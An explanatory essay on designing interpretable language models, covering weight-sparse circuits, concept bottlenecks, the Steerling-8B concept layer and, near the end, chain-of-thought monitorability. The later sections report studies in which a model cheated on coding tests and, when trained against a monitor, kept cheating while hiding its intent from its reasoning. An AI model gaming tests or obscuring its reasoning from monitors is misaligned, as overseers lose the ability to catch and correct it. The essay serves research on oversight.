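A lab could also keep its dense model and train a sparse one to explain it. The team connected the two with bridges, which translate internal numbers between the models in both directions at each layer. During training, they ran hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and trained the sparse model to make the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to follow the same stages as the dense model, as well as give the same answers.

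In the first test, the researchers changed one channel in a sparse model so that a double quotation mark looked like a single one. They then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well. Both models had only four layers and the researchers chose the channels by hand, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often it does.

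Explaining everything a frontier model does would still take too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. Developers might use the result as part of the evidence that a system is safe. The deployed model keeps its capabilities, but the sparse model is then a post-hoc tool, with the usual risk that its computation doesn't match the original model's.

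OpenAI also suggested avoiding the inefficiency by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since made progress on this in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate each dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. The values passed between the two sparse matrices become the units that people study, and each unit has only a few connections on either side.

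The group replaced all 48 of the main weight matrices in GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero values to recover the lost performance. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, while training the sparse model from scratch used 2.9 billion. The 20.6 million excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2, but a lab that already has a dense model doesn't need to repeat that training.

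The circuits were about as small as the sparse model's on two tasks and worked better on two others. However, both models kept about a third of their weights, far more than one in 1,000. Yan and colleagues also tried the method on the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

### Readable circuits that are wrong

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated OpenAI's experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third only some of them did. But several of the circuits did not describe what the full model was doing.

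In one test, the researcher used the pruning program to look for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. English doesn't follow this rule, so the model should not have learned it. The program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The program could apparently create a behaviour that the model didn't have by choosing which nodes to switch off.

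Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, but many of the circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Anyone who read such a circuit would have wrongly concluded that the model used the second method.

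OpenAI's circuits may be more reliable than the replication's. The replication froze unused nodes at zero instead of at their average because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though a circuit for choosing a pronoun might then have needed about 100 nodes.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they removed each circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks collapsed. This test should expose a circuit for a nonsense task, since the full model can't do the task anyway. It is weaker evidence against a shortcut, because a node can be essential to the full model but play a different role there than in the circuit. The long-list failure is better evidence for the bracket circuit, since it occurred in the full model. But the researchers interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks,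 and the 16-fold figure is an average over all 20.

They also say that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that an irrelevant node can take any of its usual values without affecting the result. They tested only the average value. A pruning program could also switch off random groups of nodes, so that a circuit can't succeed through one lucky combination. Nobody yet knows whether the 16-fold advantage would hold up under these tests. The replication found problems with the method of extracting circuits, and a sparse network could still be easier to understand with a better method.

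### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters across all kinds of text, without pruning. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the winning rule was that the weight matters when the token is "import" or "from".

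To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. They counted the weight as interpretable if the first step undid at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, so that a rule that always applied couldn't pass.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen. The last column uses a stricter test, in which a weight's average score across ten further samples had to pass reliably.

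| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The replication's two models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. The share of weights that could be reliably explained was more than six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the figures by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

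Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. Some of them may have a simple role that these rules can't express, because the rules rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

The advantage of sparse training also depends on how hard dense models are to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. If dense networks are already more readable than OpenAI assumed, as this result and Cammarata's estimates suggest, sparse training gains less readability in return for an efficiency penalty of 100 times or more.

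### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Much of the inefficiency of weight-sparse training comes from zeros being scattered through the weight matrices. Other designs keep these matrices dense and instead restrict which neurons are active on a given input, or which tokens exchange information.

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the final step in each neuron so that strongly active neurons suppress weak ones. The new function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a share of the total that strongly favours the largest values:

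SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*).

"Softmax Linear Units" tests an activation function that multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight within the layer. A single strong neuron keeps nearly all of its value, but four neurons at 1 each shrink to a quarter. Four neurons with the values 4, 1, 4 and 1 come out at about 2, 0, 2 and 0. The function therefore favors networks that represent each concept with its own neuron instead of spreading it over many. In blinded tests, the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

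By itself, the change made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a step that rescales each layer's output, but rescaling also amplifies faint patterns spread over many neurons. They found evidence that the network still used these patterns for superposition, which would make some features even harder to find. They considered the design a net improvement, but it shows that a method can regain performance by giving up some of the interpretability it was meant to provide.

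Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ruled out faint patterns with a stricter design that allowed exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To test how interpretable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activated each neuron in a sample, then use the description to predict that neuron's activity on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In most of the examples they studied, about a dozen neurons were enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction.

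The dense model reached that loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse one needed eight times the width. Korznikov and colleagues think the extra width could be manageable in larger models, because mixtures of experts already widen networks by similar factors without a proportional rise in computation. Their own models have five layers and were trained only on simple children's stories.

In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The layer is wide, but each token uses only a small part of it. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) adapts this design by using neurons that output exactly zero unless their input is positive, and a router that gives priority to experts likely to have few active neurons.

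Much of the testing used models trained on records of chess games, because researchers can compare each neuron with the position on the board. In preliminary experiments, a widened ordinary model scored 0.53 for how well its neurons matched features of the board, while a narrower model with a sparse autoencoder, of similar total size, scored 0.45. More sparsity usually helped, but the sparsest settings were not always the best. On ordinary text, the new design predicted better than GPT-2, and its features were more interpretable than a sparse autoencoder's. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this result is weak evidence of how much predictive accuracy a current model would lose by using the design.

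Attention is easier to make sparse in an already trained model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every possible link between two tokens. They trained the model to keep as few gates open as possible while its loss stayed below a set limit. The procedure puts more weight on accuracy when the loss rises above the limit and closes more gates when the loss is below it.

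Sparse training left GPT-2 with 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion weights, with 0.44%. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks on the two models, the sparse versions' circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer links than the originals' circuits.

Draye and colleagues say the method makes attention sparse "without sacrificing performance", but the limits they set allowed the loss to rise slightly. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo's from 2.25 to about 2.29. If OLMo's excess loss was originally 0.60 nats and the scaling exponent is 0.10, the gap of 0.04 means a compute penalty of about 1.9 times. That is much smaller than the penalty for sparse weights, and the method worked on a much larger model. However, it simplifies only the routes between tokens.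 A person can see that the model took information from a particular word, but the neurons that process the information are as hard to interpret as before.

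## Making a language model answer through named concepts

Sparse training makes a network's computation easier to trace, but someone still has to work out what each neuron or connection means. Developers can instead choose a set of named concepts in advance and train a model to use them to produce its answers.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In 2020 Koh and colleagues formalised this design as the concept bottleneck model. One part of the model scores the input on concepts that people have named, and another part computes the answer from those scores alone. Training penalises wrong concept scores as well as wrong answers, so developers need examples labelled with both the correct concepts and the correct answer.

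Suppose a company wants software to pick out the customer emails a manager should read. A network scores each email from 0 to 1 on "mentions a refund", "angry tone" and "threatens legal action". A formula multiplies the scores by 1, 1 and 3, adds them up, and sends the email to the manager if the total is at least 2. An email with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 gets 3.5. If a clerk sees that the customer didn't threaten legal action, he can set the last score to zero, which lowers the total to 1.1 and keeps the email with the clerk.

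An email about a gas leak might score near zero on all three concepts, so the manager would never see it. Gao and colleagues point out that a strict bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the concept list leaves out, which lowers accuracy.

Training can recover the accuracy by misusing the concepts. If both parts of the model learn together, the network may start giving emails about gas leaks a high score for "threatens legal action", because that gets them to the manager. The score then carries information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call concept leakage. Extra information can also be encoded in small differences between scores, such as 0.91 for one kind of email and 0.93 for another. The clerk still sees a list of three concepts, but the list misleads him. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that bypassing the concepts gives high accuracy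 but unfaithful explanations.

One remedy for leakage is to train the second part of the model on the correct concept labels instead of the network's own scores, so that it never learns to use leaked information. Another is to add a side channel, which people can't read, for information that the named concepts miss. This reduces the incentive in training to encode that information in the concept scores. CB-LLM, a 2025 version for language models, also uses adversarial training to keep information about the named concepts out of the side channel.

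### Backpacks and codebooks

A general language model needs thousands of concepts, though three may be enough for sorting emails. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues for building concepts into language models and notes that researchers have only recently begun to do this in the core of the model. Earlier designs relied on training to produce the readable units.

Hewitt and colleagues introduced the Backpack language model in 2023. It gives each word several "sense vectors", lists of numbers that can capture the word's different meanings and stay the same in every context. The model uses the context to decide how much weight each sense gets, then predicts the next word from the weighted sum. People can therefore see how much each sense contributed, and can edit a sense to change the model's behaviour everywhere. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2 with 124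 million, a 37% increase in size. But an ordinary transformer computes the weighting, and it is no easier to interpret than any other transformer.

Tamkin and colleagues' codebook features replace a model's internal numbers with combinations of a few entries from a learned list. Each entry is either in use or not, so researchers can look up the texts that activate it and try to name it. Tamkin and colleagues reported only a modest loss of performance, but Gao and colleagues caution that the tests covered fairly small models and few tasks.

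### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has used named concepts at a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights.

The team couldn't find a suitable list of concepts, so they built software to produce one. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model wrote about 500 million tags for them. The software grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and discarded incoherent groups. The language model named the remaining groups, and the team merged near-duplicates. Short lists for tone, demographic references and subjects relevant to alignment brought the total to 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus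 of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

Labelling that corpus with a model of 600 million weights takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, assuming roughly two operations per weight per token. That is a little over 2% of the compute used to train Steerling.

A language model can invent a plausible name for a meaningless group of tags, so the team had human annotators check the library. For each of 100 concepts, the team listed words that were unusually common in the passages with that label. Nine annotators who saw only these lists found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In a second test, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the lists, without knowing the names' source. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72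 or less.

The second test covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. It also tested the names given to groups of passages, not how the trained model uses the concepts. To test that, the team had a language model judge whether the words that each concept makes more likely in Steerling's output match the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many irrelevant words and 4 means a good match with a few.

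The training labels are also fairly imprecise. A language model rated the relevance of labels on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### Splitting an output score

Steerling begins with an ordinary transformer body of 32 layers. At each position in the text, the body produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. In an ordinary model this list goes straight to the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling first splits it:

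*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

Here *k* is the contribution of the known concepts, the ones in the library. Each has its own direction, also a list of 4,096 numbers, and the model adds up these directions, weighting each by how active its concept is. The term *u* is a similar sum over about 101,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels and are learned by the model. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains.

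The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of any token *y* splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = *k*·*W*(*y*) + *u*·*W*(*y*) + *ε*·*W*(*y*),

where *W*(*y*) is the output layer's list of weights for that token. Suppose the token is "goal". The concept "association football" is 0.9 active and would add 2 to the score at full strength, so it contributes 1.8. "Ice hockey" contributes 0.2, the unknown concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.4. The total is 3.5, and a reader can see exactly how much of it came from football.

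The split is exact however bad the concepts are, because the residual is *h* minus the other two terms. It would be equally exact if the library's names were shuffled at random, so exactness is not evidence that the concepts are good. Unless somebody edits a concept, the finished model gives the same output as it would with the concept layer removed.

The value of the explanation therefore depends on how much the named concepts contribute to the model's output. Training is designed to increase that contribution. It rewards the model for activating the right concepts, discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones, and randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model can't rely on it. To limit leakage, it also often replaces the model's own concept scores with the correct labels. In a trial on a smaller model, the match between concepts and their names scored about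 2.6 out of 5 when this replacement was phased out during the main stage of training, compared with 3.7 when it continued half the time.

On average, 87.6% of each prediction passes through concepts, by Madsen and colleagues' measure. This figure includes unknown concepts as well as known ones, so it is an upper limit on the share that passes through the library. The final design uses at most 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones for any one prediction.

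The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The measure credits the concepts with 10/11 of the total, or 91%, even though their contributions cancel and the final score of 1 equals the residual.

People can name some of the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode. These names are post-hoc explanations, though, and need checking like any others.

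According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the concepts supply most of the information those tasks need. But when Guide Labs trained a smaller model with no residual, it performed much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored about 31% instead of 36%, and guessing gets 25%. That model still had the unknown concepts to represent what the library missed, so a model with only the named concepts would presumably do even worse.

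### Steering by editing a concept

To make Steerling write more about a concept, a user can add that concept's direction to the model's internal numbers while it runs. Subtracting the direction should make the concept less prominent, but it can also make unrelated words more likely if their directions happen to be opposite. For example, subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" made words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The team now lowers only the scores of words that the concept would have raised.

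At first, steering failed to activate some less common concepts, no matter how strongly the team applied it, and it made the writing worse. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2 for how clearly the text expressed the concept and for how well it read. Steering had a combined score of 1.02, compared with 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. The team then trained the model to respond to edits, which raised the score for steering to 1.15.

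So editing a concept now works about as well as asking the model for it. Editing could still be useful for alignment, because a developer may need to change the behaviour of a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. But this test used ordinary concepts and a cooperative model, so it doesn't show that editing would work in that case.

### The case for a small, fixed penalty

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger. They compared autoregressive and diffusion language models, each with and without concepts. Autoregressive models predict text one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion models, such as Steerling, learn to fill in blanks, in any order within a block of text.

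For each of these four families, the team trained models of several sizes at four compute budgets and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget. This curve describes the total loss, whereas the scaling law used earlier to calculate compute penalties subtracts the irreducible loss, or loss floor. The team estimated the loss floor in a separate fit. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets. A higher exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

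| Family | Loss exponent | Loss floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

In both pairs, the exponent is higher with concepts, and the two intervals don't overlap. This doesn't fit the company's summary, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes the curves in each pair as having the same slope and a small constant gap. The paper itself calls this shift in the exponents an "offset", but if these exponents held, the penalty would shrink as models grew, and with enough compute the concept models would overtake the ordinary ones.

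Madsen and colleagues doubt that the curves are as steep as they look. Every model has the same concept library, which takes up 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling's. The small models waste capacity on it, which raises their losses and makes improvement with scale look too fast. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the conclusion, because the library's shrinking share of the weights could hide some other disadvantage that grows with scale.

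The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude stated in the paper. The four families used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The ordinary models stop at 10²⁰ and the concept models start at 10¹⁹, so the two overlap over only a tenfold range. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the most used by any of the four families.

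The loss floors don't help either. The intervals overlap within each pair, and the one for diffusion with concepts covers more than two nats. The central estimates are lower with concepts, more likely because the small models don't provide enough information to locate the floor than because the constraint lowers the loss in the long run.

Using concepts may also require larger models. For autoregressive models, tenfold more training compute called for a model 3.4 times larger without concepts and 4.2 times larger with them. The underlying exponents are 0.53 (0.50–0.55) and 0.62 (0.58–0.70). If the difference is real, then as training compute grows, the interpretable model will need more and more compute to run relative to an ordinary model trained with the same amount. The overloaded small models could be distorting this result too.

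### Steerling without a twin

The team used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling's loss. Their fit predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight-line extrapolation was much less accurate, missing by 0.47. But with the fitted floor of 1.94 nats and an exponent of 0.10 for the loss above it, the 0.11-nat error corresponds to a factor of 4.6 in compute, so the forecast is too rough to detect a compute penalty of two or three times.

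It also predicts one interpretable model's performance from that of other interpretable models, so it can't show how an ordinary model would have performed. Testing that would require training an opaque model with the same design, data and compute as Steerling but no concept layer. The paper reports no such model. Steerling's main training run took 320 chips about three weeks, so a large lab could afford to repeat it.

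Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size that other organisations trained on roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks and the six models averaged 57.8%, hence the claim that it comes within about 10% of them. It beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), though each was trained on about twice as much compute.

These results depend heavily on what the models were trained on. Steerling scored 44.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Llama 2 scored 13.1%, but Steerling's later training included extra mathematics. Llama 2 scored higher on all three tests of common sense. LLaDA 8B, which is a diffusion model like Steerling but used about twice as much compute, averaged 61.8%, ten points more than Steerling. After both were trained further to follow instructions, LLaDA scored 54.7% on a different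 set of six benchmarks and Steerling scored 33.6%.

Some of Steerling's weakness came from its training rather than its concepts. The team found that they had blanked out too much of the text late in the main training run and had included too little mathematics and code in the data. They fixed both in a shorter second stage. So we can't tell from Steerling's gap with LLaDA, or from its comparison with Llama 2, whether the concepts reduced its performance.

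Comparing models within each pair also leaves out any extra compute that diffusion itself requires. The team chose diffusion partly because a diffusion model learns what a blank means, so researchers can blank out a word in the prompt and measure the effect on the answer. If a lab switches to diffusion for this reason and needs more compute to reach the same ability, the extra compute is part of what interpretability requires.

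Guide Labs has an interest in finding that its method loses little training efficiency, because it has announced a commercial platform that runs on Steerling (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). The company has released the model's weights, so outsiders can check its explanations, but they can't measure the loss of training efficiency from the weights alone. Even a severalfold loss would be small beside the 100- to 1,000-fold loss for networks with few connections.

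### What the concepts can reveal about aims

The concept layer may reduce efficiency only slightly because it changes little of the model. It sits between the transformer and the output, and the 32 layers that determine which concepts to activate are as opaque as those of any other language model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

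Suppose the bank from the earlier examples uses Steerling to assess a mortgage application, and the model answers "refuse". The concept layer might show that "credit risk" raised the score for that word, and that no concept for a demographic group contributed. But the transformer could have activated "credit risk" because of the applicant's address. To find out, the auditor would have to change the address and run the model again, a test that works just as well on a model without a concept layer.

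It is even harder to see what a model is trying to achieve. The library consists mostly of topics, and only 8 of its 33,732 labels concern alignment. The labels come from a model that reads short passages of text. A convincing lie in the training data gets the same labels as an honest statement, so training on those labels can't make the known concepts distinguish the two. An unknown concept might distinguish them, but someone would have to find it with post-hoc tools. The split also explains the choice of only one token at a time, while a plan may extend over thousands.

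The layer is better suited to finding and suppressing unwanted subjects. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a prompt that leads Steerling to write instructions for making explosive devices. The company identifies the concepts that contributed most to the harmful text, then suppresses them without retraining the model. This could quickly fix a known problem, but it begins with an output that somebody has already recognised as harmful, so it doesn't help with failures that testing misses.

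In a short forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptic worried that training on labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts didn't affect its decisions. In this design, editing the concepts changes the output, which partly answers the worry but doesn't rule out leakage.

The same worry applies to the claim that interpretability improves with scale. Larger models did better on all four of the paper's measures of interpretability, but training directly encourages three of them. The fourth, the match between concepts and the words they promote, is better evidence because the main training run doesn't reward it.

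Later training can also undo some of the separation between known and unknown concepts. The measure of their overlap, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the team trained Steerling to follow instructions. The team did not try reinforcement learning, and nobody yet knows whether the concepts would keep their meanings through it.

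## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

Steerling's concept layer reveals little about what the model is planning. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, is the nearest thing to a readable plan in today's language models. Developers introduced it because models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, not for oversight. To keep the reasoning readable, a lab may have to turn down more efficient or more powerful methods that put less of it into words.

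### Why writing is a bottleneck

In a transformer, attention lets higher layers use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the results from higher layers can return to lower layers only through the token the model picks. A 32-layer model can therefore carry out at most 32 layers' worth of dependent steps before it has to output a token and read it back as input.

A model multiplying 47 by 86 might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the total is 4,042. Once the partial products are in the text, the layers only have to add them. A large model could do this calculation without writing anything, but a long enough one won't fit in a single pass through the layers. The model then has to write down intermediate results, and people can follow the calculation because the model depends on them.

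A token of text can carry far less information than the internal state behind it. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. If the internal state consists of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, it can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.

Some of the reasoning never reaches the text. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a proposal from a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, notes that models prepare for later tokens. Researchers can often find information about a token in the model's internal numbers several positions before the token appears. The text should therefore be most informative on tasks that are too long for the layers to handle alone. This matches a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues, reported in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), that reasoning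 is easier to monitor when a task requires multi-step computation.

### What readers can learn from the text

Researchers often test whether written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention that. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned about 25% of the hints it used, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those are poor results, but copying a hint is easy enough that the models could do it without writing it down.

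Many researchers now aim for monitorability, a weaker goal than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. If the bank's mortgage system writes "this address is in a poor area, so refuse", an auditor can act on that sentence even if it leaves out most of what the network computed.

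An earlier OpenAI study, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps to catch cheating. The researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model as it trained on coding tasks, where it sometimes got the tests to pass without doing the work. The monitor caught 95% of two widespread kinds of cheating when it read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it read only the actions and outputs.

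About 77% of the first monitor's alarms matched one of the two known kinds of cheating, compared with 81% of the second's, though some of the other alarms may have been correct about other kinds. The researchers chose the two known kinds because a simple text search could find them in hindsight, so the 95% may not hold for subtler misbehaviour. Even so, a weaker model monitored a stronger one quite well, which it could hardly have done by reading the stronger model's weights.

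### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, a model passes on its intermediate results as vectors of numbers instead of words. Hao and colleagues at Meta published an early method, Coconut, in December 2024. Coconut feeds the model's final internal state directly back to the first layer, instead of converting it to a token first as an ordinary model does, so the full vector carries over to the next step. The researchers began with a model trained on written solutions and replaced the written steps with latent ones a few at a time.

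Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, which was already an old model. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the model scored 42.9% with written reasoning, 34.1% with Coconut and 16.5% when it had to answer immediately. Coconut took about 8 steps per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On logic puzzles that require searching through a web of linked facts, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. They think this is because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one.

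Latent reasoning has its own drawback, which is slower training. When a model learns from written solutions, every token is available in advance, so the computer can process them all in parallel. It has to compute latent steps one after another, because each depends on the last. This is one reason why labs could keep reasoning in text without losing much.

Looped transformers are a compromise. They run the same layers several times before choosing each token, so a 32-layer model that loops four times can do 128 layers of sequential computation per token. ByteDance's Ouro models, published in 2025, loop four times. The version with 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. However, four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10.4 billion, so most of the saving is in memory.

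OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). The Information, a technology news site, published the report at the start of September 2026, and it prompted Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, to warn that OpenAI was about to cross a safety redline. A looped model still has to pass its results through tokens, so it departs less from readable reasoning than Coconut or the models in the *AI 2027* scenario, which reason in vectors.

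A lab that keeps its model's reasoning in text gives up any advantage such designs offer. In the small experiments, text was more accurate than latent reasoning on GSM8K but about 20 percentage points less accurate on the logic puzzles. However, Coconut's comparison did not hold compute equal, and Ouro compared looped models with ordinary ones rather than latent reasoning with text. Neither measures how much extra compute a frontier-size model would need to reason in text.

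### Leaving the content of the reasoning unrewarded

A lab can also lose readable reasoning without changing the network's design. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and lets it reason in whatever way helps. Because the monitor in Baker and colleagues' study was so good at finding cheating, the obvious next step was to lower the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating.

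Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. At first, the model became more capable without cheating more than it would have otherwise. With further training, it kept cheating at a significant rate, but its written reasoning no longer showed the intent, so the monitor flagged less cheating and its verdicts stopped being informative. This is hard to detect from the outside, so they suggest that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning altogether.

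Baker and colleagues call what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning monitorable a "monitorability tax". It includes the early gains from training against the monitor, but other losses may matter more commercially. Answers cost less when the reasoning is shorter or the model does more computation per token. Companies might also want to show customers the reasoning, which would then have to follow the same content rules as the answer. They can avoid training the reasoning to follow those rules by having a second model write a summary for customers. Baker and colleagues see no equally easy way to avoid the other losses. They expect developers to have to accept slightly weaker models or more expensive answers, but do not estimate how much weaker or more expensive.

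Some rewards depend only on the form of the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, almost entirely on whether its answers were right, and the model mixed languages while reasoning. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If the target is English and 180 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.9.

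DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 says that rewarding the model for reasoning in a consistent language slightly reduced its performance, and that the company accepted the loss because people find the result easier to read. In a later test on a model with seven billion weights, the reward kept the language consistent throughout training, while consistency declined without it. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. R1 is a rare case of a major model whose developer knowingly gave up some performance for readability. However, the reward improves only legibility, so a reader can follow all of the reasoning and still not learn what influenced the answer.

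### A smaller model that thinks for longer

"Monitorability tax" has a second meaning that is easier to quantify. In a 2025 evaluation, described in full in *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI examined whether a lab could swap a large model for a smaller one that writes more.

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more room to reason inside its layers, while a smaller model has to write down more of its steps. To test whether this makes smaller models easier to monitor, the researchers pretrained a series of models with amounts of compute that spanned a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at settings where they were equally capable.

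The researchers measured monitorability with 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, they change something in the model's situation, such as by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can find evidence of the change in the model's reasoning. In the second kind, experts list every valid way to solve a problem, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took. The third kind tests whether the monitor can predict behaviour that the researchers can check directly, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

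The score, called g-mean², is

(share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone).

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases in which a hint influenced the model, and correctly leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged, scores 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if a model cheats in only 1% of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

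OpenAI found that a lab could generally replace a large model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller model running at higher effort. The smaller model could be about as capable and much easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. OpenAI's summary does not give an overall figure for the extra compute.

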